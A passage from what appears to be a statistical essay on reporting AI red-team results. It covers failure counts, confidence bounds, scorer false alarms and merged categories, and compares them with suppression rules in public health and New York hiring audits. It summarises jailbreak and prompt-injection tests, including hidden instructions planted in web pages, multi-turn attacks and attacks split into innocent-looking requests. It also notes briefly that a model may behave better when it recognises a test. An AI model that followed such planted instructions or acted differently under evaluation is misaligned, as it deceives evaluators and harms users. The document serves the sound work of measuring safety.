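A minimum of ten failures would suppress the Claude 2 result if failures were counted by prompt, because only four prompts produced failures. If they were counted by response, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the result met the minimum.

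### Kaur's review of nine developer documents

The Claude 2 card was unusually informative for its time. In a preliminary review of nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials for a rate of harmful output. Kaur doesn't name the result, but the Claude 2 figure fits the description. None of the documents reported how closely related the trials were.

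Suppressing counts below ten would therefore have made little difference to those documents, because they contained hardly any counts to suppress.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with one entry for each category of harm. Each entry lists the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, ρ, the effective sample size and other details about the test. Developers already have most of the counts, so reporting them takes almost no extra work.

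However, the template defines *m* as the number of responses per prompt, while Kaur's explanation of the design effect defines it as the size of a family of related prompts. If the developer in the invented example had sampled only one answer to each of its 42 cyberattack prompts, it would enter 1 for *m* and get an effective sample size of 42, whatever ρ was. The calculation would ignore the six prompt templates. The template needs a separate line for the number of prompt families.

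### System cards from September 2026

Developers now publish much longer system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra summarises its results on harmful requests in words, reporting that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and human red-teaming. The full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts, static jailbreaks and multi-turn jailbreaks. This is sensible because a multi-turn conversation is a different unit from a single prompt.

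Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, mostly gives rates with margins of error. For some tests, readers can calculate the failure count from the rate. The first three rows below show results for the model without the instructions Anthropic adds on its own website.

| Test | Unit and stated size | Published result | Failures |
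|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | Prompts, number not stated | 94.67% harmless | Unknown |
| Harmful election requests | 300 prompts | 99.67% harmless | 1, by arithmetic |
| Suicide and self-harm | Conversations, number not stated | 60% appropriate | Unknown |
| Malicious coding | 61 prompts, 10 runs each | 90.3% refused | 59 runs, by arithmetic |
| Malicious computer use | 112 tasks | 85.71% refused | 16 tasks, by arithmetic |
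| Hidden instructions from an attacker | 7,124 runs | 0.1% of single attempts succeeded | 5 runs, stated |

The breakdown by category is incomplete. The card combines the 16 policy areas into one rate for single prompts and gives separate rates for only a few subjects, such as child safety and elections. The 112 computer tasks cover three risk areas but have only one overall rate.

The election result shows why counts are more useful than a rounded rate. Anthropic reports 99.67 per cent plus or minus 0.66 points, a range that extends above 100 per cent. A reader who knows there was 1 failure in 300 can calculate the exact interval for the failure rate, about 0.01 to 1.8 per cent.

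Even a stated number of prompts may not be the denominator. In the same table, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, has a wrongful refusal rate of 0.17 per cent on 300 harmless election requests, which is half a request. For models that let users choose whether to use "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it answers, Anthropic probably pools the results with and without it. One refusal in 600 responses would give 0.17 per cent. Fable 5.1 always uses thinking, so its row would have half as many responses.

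The result for conversations about suicide and self-harm is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of 14 points either way. If this is an ordinary 95 per cent margin for independent conversations, there were roughly 44 to 51 of them. But Anthropic built its test of influence operations by generating ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If the self-harm test had a similar structure and its margin allows for conversations sharing a scenario, there could have been many more, and readers can't tell which is the case.

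The malicious coding test has the opposite gap from the Claude 2 card. Readers can work out that the model failed to refuse in 59 of 610 runs, but not how many of the 61 prompts produced those failures. The number could be anywhere from six to 59. If the model failed on six prompts almost every time, readers learn little more about other malicious requests from 610 runs than they would have from 61.

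In the test with hidden instructions, an attacker plants text in a web page or file that the model finds while working. The attacker succeeded in 0.1 per cent of single attempts, but the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts was 1.0 per cent. The card gives only rates for each category. For fifteen attempts, these were 4.1 per cent when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3 per cent for coding and 0.0 per cent for other tools. The card gives exact counts by which model handled the run, with 4 successes in 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself and 1 in 1,653 that the safeguards passed to an older model. A minimum of ten successful attacks would withhold both counts and their total of 5, despite more than 7,000 runs.

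Some of the outside testing in the card has no usable denominator. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested the model's resistance to cyberattack requests, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and reported 11 candidate breaches. In ten of the eleven, the testers had split an attack into several innocent-looking requests, so the natural trial is a whole session, not a single request. Dividing breaches by requests, which gives 0.17 per cent, therefore doesn't produce a failure rate, and the card doesn't give the number of sessions.

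Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker got useful information for none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. For each category, Anthropic reports the number of questions and the number that yielded useful information, counting each question once however many times the attacker tried it. A rule that required at least ten failures before reporting a count would hide the two dual-use failures.

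## What one failure, or none, shows in a small category

If a minimum count hides Gray Swan's two dual-use failures, what readers lose depends on what they wanted to know. A single genuine failure shows that a model is capable of that kind of failure. Estimating how often the model fails takes more trials, and comparing that rate with another model's, or with its rate in another category, takes even more.

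| Independent trials needed to… | Failure rate of 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 30% | 100 | 1,100 | 11,100 |
| have an 80% chance of detecting that another model fails half as often | about 340 per model | 3,679 per model | about 37,000 per model |

Kaur calculated the figure of 3,679, which allows a 5 per cent chance of announcing an improvement that isn't there. The other figures follow from standard formulas. Ten trials aren't enough for any of these purposes. If the model failed 10 per cent of the time, about 35 per cent of ten-trial tests would still show no failures.

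### One failure in eight trials

The biological weapons row of the invented table has 1 failure in 8 trials. If the reviewers judged that answer correctly, the chatbot can give harmful help with biological weapons, and later refusals would not change that. But its failure rate is very uncertain, with an exact 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 53 per cent.

Health statisticians rarely need a table to show that an event can happen. People already know that adults under 45 can have strokes, so they lose little besides the number itself when a health department withholds an unstable stroke rate for that group. But before a red-team test, people may not know whether a chatbot can be talked into helping with a weapon, and one failure is enough to show that it can. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red-teaming an "existence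 proof" and exempts it from most of its criticism of attack success rates. A developer can read the conversation in which the chatbot failed, work out what went wrong and fix it without knowing the rate.

All this assumes that the model really failed, but the scorer may have made a mistake. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six automated scorers on 730 answers that people had already labelled. Even the best scorer wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of failed attacks as successes in one set of answers and 3.9 per cent in the other. In the second set, over a third of the answers that one of the weaker scorers flagged as successes were false alarms.

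A result of "1 of 8" is weak evidence if it rests only on an automated scorer. At a false-alarm rate of 5.8 per cent, a scorer would flag at least one of eight harmless answers about 38 per cent of the time. Over all 500 trials, it would raise about 29 false alarms even if the chatbot never failed, and the invented table has only 38 failures. The false-alarm rate may be lower in a test where most answers are plain refusals, which are easier to score.

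The remedy takes little work when only one answer is flagged, because an expert can read it. Suppose the expert wrongly confirms one false alarm in twenty. The chance of a confirmed false alarm among the eight trials then falls from 38 to about 2 per cent. Kaur measures the strength of a reproduced finding as 1 divided by the chance that the same procedure would produce it from a model incapable of the harm. By that formula, the flagged answer has a strength of 2.6 before the expert reads it and over 40 once the expert confirms it. These are upper limits, because the formula assumes that the procedure always finds a failure the model is capable of.

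The developer can also run the prompt again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found this worthwhile for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The verdict on a single answer agreed with the majority verdict on twenty answers for 92.5 per cent of prompts, and using three answers raised the agreement to 95 per cent. But the scorer may still have been right if the harmful answer doesn't come back. A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in ten will draw none in ten reruns about 35 per cent of the time. The developer should therefore save the original answer, so that an expert can confirm it even if the chatbot never repeats it.

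Some apparent scoring errors are disagreements about what is being scored. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a human review of 25 cases in which an AI judge seemed to have flagged a sound answer. In 22, the judge had caught a real error, though not the one the researchers had planted. Two were mistakes in the researchers' labels, one was unclear, and none was definitely a false alarm. A red-team reviewer needs the same written criterion as the scorer, or the review may only replace one definition of harm with another. *What Counts as Attack Success?* adds that people can judge the same content differently across languages and cultures.

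### No failures in twenty trials

The privacy row has no failures in 20 trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, each trial has a chance of 1 − *p* of being harmless, and the chance that all *n* trials are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 trials, that chance is 36 per cent if the rate is 5 per cent, and 12 per cent if the rate is 10 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which it drops to 5 per cent:

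(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 trials this gives 13.9 per cent. The bound is one-sided, so the whole 5 per cent allowance for error goes to the upper end. The two-sided method used for the other intervals in the table would give 16.8 per cent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the exact method returns a lower limit of zero whenever a test finds no harmful output. A clean result therefore can't show whether a model never fails or fails occasionally.

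A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same bound. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends the shortcut for samples above 30.

| Trials with no failures | Exact one-sided 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
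|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, warn doctors against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. The usual rules for small cells encourage this mistake. With a minimum of ten failures and the customary exemption for zeros, the developer would withhold 3 failures out of 42 and 1 out of 8 but publish 0 out of 20. Readers who see a "c" know that a figure is missing, but those who see "0.0%" may well conclude that the chatbot is safe on privacy, although the upper bound of 13.9 per cent is higher than the measured rate in every other row. If the chatbot failed on privacy at its overall rate of 7.6 per cent, a test of this size would still produce no failures about one time in five.

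Ordinary error bars make things worse because the usual formula estimates uncertainty from the observed rate, so a rate of zero gets a margin of error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show the problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval, an approximate method that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval. The simplest Bayesian interval starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible, then updates on the results.

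| Method (two-sided 95%) | 1 failure in 8 | 0 failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | −10.4% to 35.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 2.2% to 47.1% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible at first | 2.8% to 48.2% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| Exact | 0.3% to 52.7% | 0% to 16.8% |

The last three methods differ by a few points, which hardly matters when the interval covers half the scale. Only the usual formula would seriously mislead anybody.

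The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that hidden instructions on web pages failed to hijack Claude Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent samples of the attacks that users will face, the upper bound on the success rate would be 2.3 per cent per scenario. The same article mentions a more general test by Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time within fifteen attempts. *Eval-Pair Matrix* handles its own zero better, because it gives an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the false-alarm rate after counting none in 25 reviewed cases. If the unclear case was a false alarm, the result is 1 in 25 and the bound rises to nearly 18 per cent.

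A much larger test with no failures still covers only the kinds of attack that testers tried. In one public challenge, some 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.05 per cent, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that this result doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. Official statistics often come closer to complete coverage. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99 per cent of residents report no burglaries, which is much better evidence that burglaries are rare than the same report from 10 per cent of them. A death register is also nearly complete, whereas no test can cover every prompt that people might type into a chatbot.

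Even one prompt can produce many different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

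These results depend on a very accurate scorer. One that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63 per cent of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the scorer was better than that, at least on Olmo's answers. A scorer can also miss failures. If the developer's reviewers caught only 80 per cent of harmful answers about privacy, the upper bound for 0 of 20 would rise from 13.9 to about 17 per cent.

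### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound shows which rates a clean result makes implausible. Kaur asks how much the same result should change the beliefs of someone deciding between two particular rates. The main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench list, and compares a model that gives harmful answers 0.1 per cent of the time with one that does so half as often.

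Finding one failure in 520 prompts, or none, should not much change anyone's view of whether the model is the riskier or the safer one. The riskier model would get through all 520 prompts without a failure 59.4 per cent of the time, and the safer one 77.1 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would, after a clean result, put the chance that the model is the riskier one at about 44 per cent. After one failure, the ratio would be 1.54 and the chance about 61 per cent.

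In general, if the riskier model fails at rate *p* and the safer one at rate *rp*, the likelihood ratios are:

no failures: [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

one failure: (1/*r*) × [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]ⁿ⁻¹

The next table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts from bits into factors. A factor of 2 towards the safer model means the result was twice as likely if the model was the safer one.

| Riskier rate (safer rate is half) | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
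|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 towards safer | 6.8 towards safer |
| 0.5% | 3.7 towards safer | 1.8 towards safer |
| 0.1% | 1.3 towards safer | 1.5 towards riskier |
| 0.01% | 1.03 towards safer | 1.9 towards riskier |

When failures are rare, one failure in *n* trials is stronger evidence for the higher of two possible failure rates than no failures is for the lower. If the lower rate is *r* times the higher, the two results are equally strong when the higher rate is about ln(1/*r*) ÷ [2*n*(1 − *r*)]. With a lower rate half the higher, this is 0.133 per cent, or one in 750, for 520 prompts and about 3.5 per cent for the 20 privacy trials.

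Kaur's summary describes a clean result as "outweighing" a single failure above this rate, which readers could easily misunderstand. At a rate of 1 per cent, both results favour the safer model, because the riskier one should have failed about five times in 520 prompts. One failure is weaker evidence of safety than none. A single genuine failure still proves the model capable of the harm. Kaur treats capability as a separate question, on which a clean result gives almost no evidence when the harm is rare.

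The analysis also gives the number of prompts that a clean test needs.

| What a clean result would achieve | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds towards the safer model by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Be less than 5% probable at the stated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

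The second row is the same calculation as the upper bound. It doesn't account for how well a safer model would do. Even a model that failed half as often, at 0.5 per cent, would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure, so shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes more prompts. The factor a regulator should demand depends on the stakes. In Kaur's example, a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a factor of 100.

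If testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials and the riskier rate is below about 0.0014 per cent, a test with no failures will shift the odds by less than a factor of two. Kaur doesn't claim that biological weapons or any other category has a rate that low, because the true rates are mostly unmeasured. The lack of measured rates also makes the table less useful to a developer, who has to assume a rate before looking up the number of prompts. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing the highest rate it would tolerate.

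The calculations assume independent trials, a fixed scoring rule and test prompts that represent real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another prompt list against 9,089 queries from real users, and found that the prompts within each list resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But ordinary queries aren't attacks, so the lists could still resemble what attackers type. A clean result would also be weaker evidence if the model recognised the test and behaved better during it.

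Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company, and the paper's favorable assessment of skilled attack campaigns suits a business that tests security. But anyone can check the formulas. The paper also assumes that an evaluator will know how often a campaign succeeds against a model that is actually safe, which is more doubtful.

### Comparing categories and models

Biological weapons has the highest failure rate in the invented table, at 12.5 per cent against 9 per cent for fraud. If the chatbot were equally prone to fail in both categories, there would be about a 54 per cent chance that at least one of their 19 combined failures fell among the eight biological weapons trials. The table is therefore not good evidence that the chatbot is more prone to fail on biological weapons than on fraud.

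The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend puts the probability that the weapons rate is higher at about 79 per cent. This overstates the evidence, because the method starts by treating a failure rate of 90 per cent as just as plausible as one of 5 per cent, and eight trials are too few to outweigh that assumption. If we instead expect failure rates of around 8 per cent, the probability falls to about 49 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the neutral starting assumption because they want the test results alone to determine the error bars, but with eight trials the answer depends on which assumption is chosen.

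Two models are easier to compare than two categories, because both models can answer the same prompts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend pairing the models' answers to each prompt, so that differences in prompt difficulty mostly cancel out. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the difficulty of each test item. In a small category, these estimates could help show whether a high failure rate comes from the subject or from a few unusually hard prompts.

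Running more trials does not make two attack success rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that such rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable in principle and each test measures its quantity accurately. They find that published comparisons often fail one or both conditions.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study by Huang and colleagues of attacks on Llama 2, an older Meta model. The study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival, but its method had 392 answers to choose from for each prompt, while the rival had one. A prompt with a 1 per cent chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try has a 98 per cent chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered prompts to a version of Llama 2, fifty times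 each, on a setting that makes answers more random. They got at least one success on 83 per cent of the prompts, close to the 88 per cent that another study had reported for its best jailbreak, though the two studies used different scorers.

The number of attempts can even change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, until they had sampled about 1,000 answers per request. Beyond that point, Llama gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen. Longer conversations can also change the result. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, measured a jailbreak success rate of 4.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 at baseline and 78.5 per cent over several turns.

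Scoring errors can also create a difference between models that doesn't exist. If a scorer catches a share *t* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless answers, a model with a true failure rate *a* will have an average measured rate of

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the scorer correctly judges 80 per cent of each model's answers. Because the scorer makes different kinds of mistake on each model, one appears to fail 46 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which scorers often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

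False alarms distort the measured failure rate more when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails 1 per cent of the time, and the scorer catches 90 per cent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 3.9 per cent. The measured rate would average 4.8 per cent, and about four fifths of the recorded failures would be false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the scorer's accuracy separately for each model and each method of attack. A developer that breaks results down by category should report it for each category too, since an automated scorer may well be less accurate on chemistry than on insults.

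The prompts may not belong in their category. One published set had ten prompts for each of 16 types of forbidden request, and the reported attack success rates on political activities were above 80 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read those ten prompts and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. They considered seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The category would meet a minimum of ten trials, and quite possibly a rule against publishing counts below eight failures, while measuring very little about safety.

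### Setting a minimum before the test

A red team can usually run more trials, unlike a health department, which has to work with the cases it has. It therefore makes more sense for a red team to use a minimum count to plan the test than to decide afterwards what to hide.

Medical researchers already do this with the zero-failure formula. Carter and Woolson rearrange it to find how many patients a pilot study needs:

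*n* = ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the highest rate the researchers would accept and α is the allowance for error. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31 per cent of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take cisplatin with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90 per cent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 per cent.

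The developer would need 59 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the chatbot's failure rate on biological weapons is below 5 per cent, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1 per cent. It should plan for the possibility of a failure, because even a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 trials without one. One failure in 59 trials would raise the upper bound to about 8 per cent, but that result would still be far more informative than one failure in 8.

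The developer could get more precise figures for the small categories without adding trials by dividing the 500 equally among all the categories. Each would then have about 83 trials, and a category with no failures would have an upper bound of 3.5 per cent. The figures for fraud and hate speech would become less precise, and the extra answers about weapons would need expert reviewers. If the developer mainly wants to know whether its safeguards work on the most dangerous subjects, the equal split is probably still worthwhile.

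Testers should fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per cent and a tester stops at the first failure, reporting "1 of 8" if it comes on the eighth trial. Over many such tests, the reported rates would average nearly 16 per cent. A developer could also understate the failure rate by stopping while a category still had no failures.

Testers can estimate the rate of very rare failures without needing as many samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 0.01 per cent, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. The method needs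 access to the model's internals, which developers have and most outside testers don't. A minimum failure count would also mean little here, because the unsafe version can produce hundreds of failures even when the original model's estimated rate is tiny.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast risk from tests that may contain no failures. They measure how probable a harmful answer is for each prompt, even if the model doesn't give one, and extrapolate from the ten most dangerous prompts to the worst one likely to turn up in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin, and the forecasts assume that real users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Still, tests in a category with no failures can provide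 information about risk that readers would miss whether the report published the zero or withheld it.

ExecutiveGov reports that, under draft NIST guidance, evaluators should publish confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. Planning a minimum number of trials fits that advice. If the developer aims for 59 trials on biological weapons but its reviewers have time to judge only eight, it can print "1 of 8, 59 planned" with the interval beside it, so readers will know what the test found and how much remains to be done.

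## What is lost when small categories are merged or left out

A developer that considers a result of "1 of 8" too small to print can merge its row with another category or leave it out. Merging keeps every trial in the table but hides which category the failures came from. Leaving rows out can give readers a false impression of the overall results. Researchers have measured some of these losses in hiring, public health and schools.

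### Biological weapons and cyberattacks in one row

In the invented table, the chatbot failed in 1 of 8 trials on biological weapons and 3 of 42 on cyberattack help. Merging the two rows would give 4 failures in 50 trials, or 8.0 per cent, close to the overall rate of 7.6 per cent. A reader could easily conclude that the chatbot fails at about its usual rate in both categories.

The merged row is weak evidence about the failure rate for biological weapons, because 84 per cent of its trials are about cyberattacks. Anywhere from none to all of its four failures could have come from the eight biological weapons trials. Even a reader who knows how many trials each category had can say only that the failure rate for biological weapons was between 0 and 50 per cent.

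The merged rate also depends on the mix of trials. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rates are 20 per cent for biological weapons and 5 per cent for cyberattacks. With 8 biological weapons trials and 42 cyberattack trials, the merged rate would average 7.4 per cent. If the developer's next test had 25 trials of each, the average would be 12.5 per cent, although the chatbot hadn't changed.

Merging also does little for reliability here. The exact 95 per cent interval for 4 failures in 50 trials is 2.2 to 19.2 per cent, which is still too wide for the American standard for proportions. Under a ten-failure minimum, the developer would still have to withhold the merged row. Adding self-harm would bring it to only 8 failures in 130 trials, so the developer would have to add hate speech or fraud as well, and the row would then cover most of the subjects in the test.

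### When merging is sound

Merging categories loses little if they involve similar harm, the chatbot fails in them for similar reasons, and the developer chose the grouping before seeing the results. Requests for fake invoices and fake charity appeals probably meet the first two conditions, since both are fraud and the same training probably makes the chatbot refuse both. Biological weapons and cyberattacks differ in severity and may have separate safeguards. If one filter screens questions about pathogens and another screens computer code, readers can't tell from a merged rate which filter needs work.

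The third condition matters because a small category can disappear into almost any other. The next table shows the possible partners for biological weapons.

| Biological weapons merged with (invented data) | Failures and trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 19 of 208 | 9.1% |
| Hate speech | 13 of 158 | 8.2% |
| Cyberattack help | 4 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Self-harm | 5 of 88 | 5.7% |
| Privacy | 1 of 28 | 3.6% |

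All five rows meet a minimum of ten trials. A developer that had already seen the results could choose to report the privacy row, which has the lowest rate in the table, perhaps under the heading "sensitive information".

A developer can sometimes keep each type of harm separate by combining results in another way. Education Next's *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light* describes how American schools do this. Suppose a school has 20 Hispanic pupils in third grade, 15 in fourth and 9 in fifth, and its state requires 30 pupils before a group's test scores count. No grade has enough, but the three together have 44. The school could also combine two years of results for one grade. Similarly, a red team could combine trials on biological weapons across methods of attack or successive versions of the chatbot, though combining versions can hide whether the latest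 one is worse.

Oregon also merges racial groups, but only when none of them is large enough to count separately, so merging adds data that would otherwise be missing without replacing more detailed data. The federal government told Delaware to revise a plan that used a merged group without also using the separate groups. Oregon's approach would suit a red-team report reasonably well, provided the developer named the merged categories and gave the number of trials from each.

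### New York's 2 per cent rule

New York City's rules for testing AI hiring tools set a minimum size below which a category may be left out. The city's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit each year of automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate, the share of applicants it selects, for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages the group.

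The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York allows an auditor to exclude a category from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The published summary must still give the number of applicants in that category, their selection rate and the auditor's justification for the exclusion. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the summary must replace the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of those applicants who score above the median.

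This is much milder than suppression, because any reader can calculate the omitted official ratio by dividing the excluded group's rate by the highest one. A developer that followed this rule would leave biological weapons out of a ranking of categories but still print its result, "1 of 8".

The city's own worked example shows why an auditor might want to use the exclusion and why readers might object. Of its 14 combinations of sex and race, only Native American women have an impact ratio below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 of them, which gives a ratio of 0.789. The example includes this ratio, but the auditor could have left it out because these women make up only about 0.7 per cent of the data. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

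Unlike a fixed count, a percentage minimum rises with the size of the dataset. With 100,000 applicants, a 2 per cent minimum means an auditor can omit the ratio for a group of 1,999, even though a selection rate based on that many people has a margin of error of little more than two percentage points. In a small dataset, the same rule keeps groups that are far too small. The city's second example has 168 applicants, and the auditor can't exclude the four Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4 per cent of the data. Three of the four scored above the median, and their rate of 75 per cent ties for the highest, so it is one of the two benchmarks for the other groups.

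In the invented table, 2 per cent of the 500 trials is ten, so the 2 per cent rule would exclude biological weapons, just as a minimum of ten trials does. If the developer ran 50,000 trials in the same proportions, 800 would be on biological weapons. A minimum of ten would then allow that row, but the 2 per cent rule would still exclude it.

### Which groups the audits left out

Two groups would fall below 2 per cent in any audit whose applicants resembled New York City's population. American Indians and Alaska Natives made up about 0.2 per cent of New Yorkers in 2020 and Pacific Islanders about 0.04 per cent, according to census figures in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2024). People of two or more races made up 3.4 per cent, but the men and the women in that group each fall below 2 per cent when counted separately.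 An employer with a million applicants in these proportions could omit the ratio for American Indians and Alaska Natives, even though there would be more than 2,000 of them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells auditing software, want the city to remove the 2 per cent rule.

Published audits also leave out small groups. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search of 391 employers that found 18 with posted audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that this earlier study collected 386 impact ratios from 13 distinct audit reports, and that 20 per cent had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. Gerchick and colleagues then examined 116 audits themselves and found that auditors frequently used the 2 per cent rule to omit ratios for Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

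A larger problem was applicants whose race or sex nobody had recorded. This affected 83 per cent of the audits, and in several the applicants with missing details far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

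*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the applicants whose category is unknown belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the city's first example, the tool selected 18 of 41 Native American applicants, and 250 applicants had an unknown race or sex. If race was unknown for all 250, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 6 to 92 per cent, and its impact ratio, published as 0.85, could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

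Among audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under these assumptions. The assumptions are extreme, since the missing people can't all belong to every group at once. When Gerchick and colleagues spread them across the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28 per cent. The lower figure is more realistic and still large enough to make a clean audit much less reassuring.

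The accounting firm PwC (2026) published audit results for a tool it planned to introduce in June, without taking a position on whether the law covers it. The dataset had 95,715 application records but none for Pacific Islanders or Native Americans. The table also has no row for women of two or more races. The summary gives no count or rate for them and no reason for omitting them.

Readers can recover most of that row by subtraction. The table lists 3,955 applicants of two or more races, of whom 2,520 were men. That leaves at most 1,435 women, or about 1.7 per cent of the applicants in the breakdown by sex and race. The tool passed 1,232 of them, or 86 per cent, almost the same as the highest rate in the table. Readers can't do the same for the two Indigenous groups, because they have no totals to subtract from.

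In another 2026 audit, a merged category still fell below the minimum. Upwage's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), an internal audit by a recruiting company, covers 58,717 interviews, so its 2 per cent minimum is about 1,175 people. Upwage combined Pacific Islanders, American Indians, Alaska Natives and people of two or more races into an "Other" category of 103 people. It published the category's selection rate, 82 per cent, but no impact ratio.

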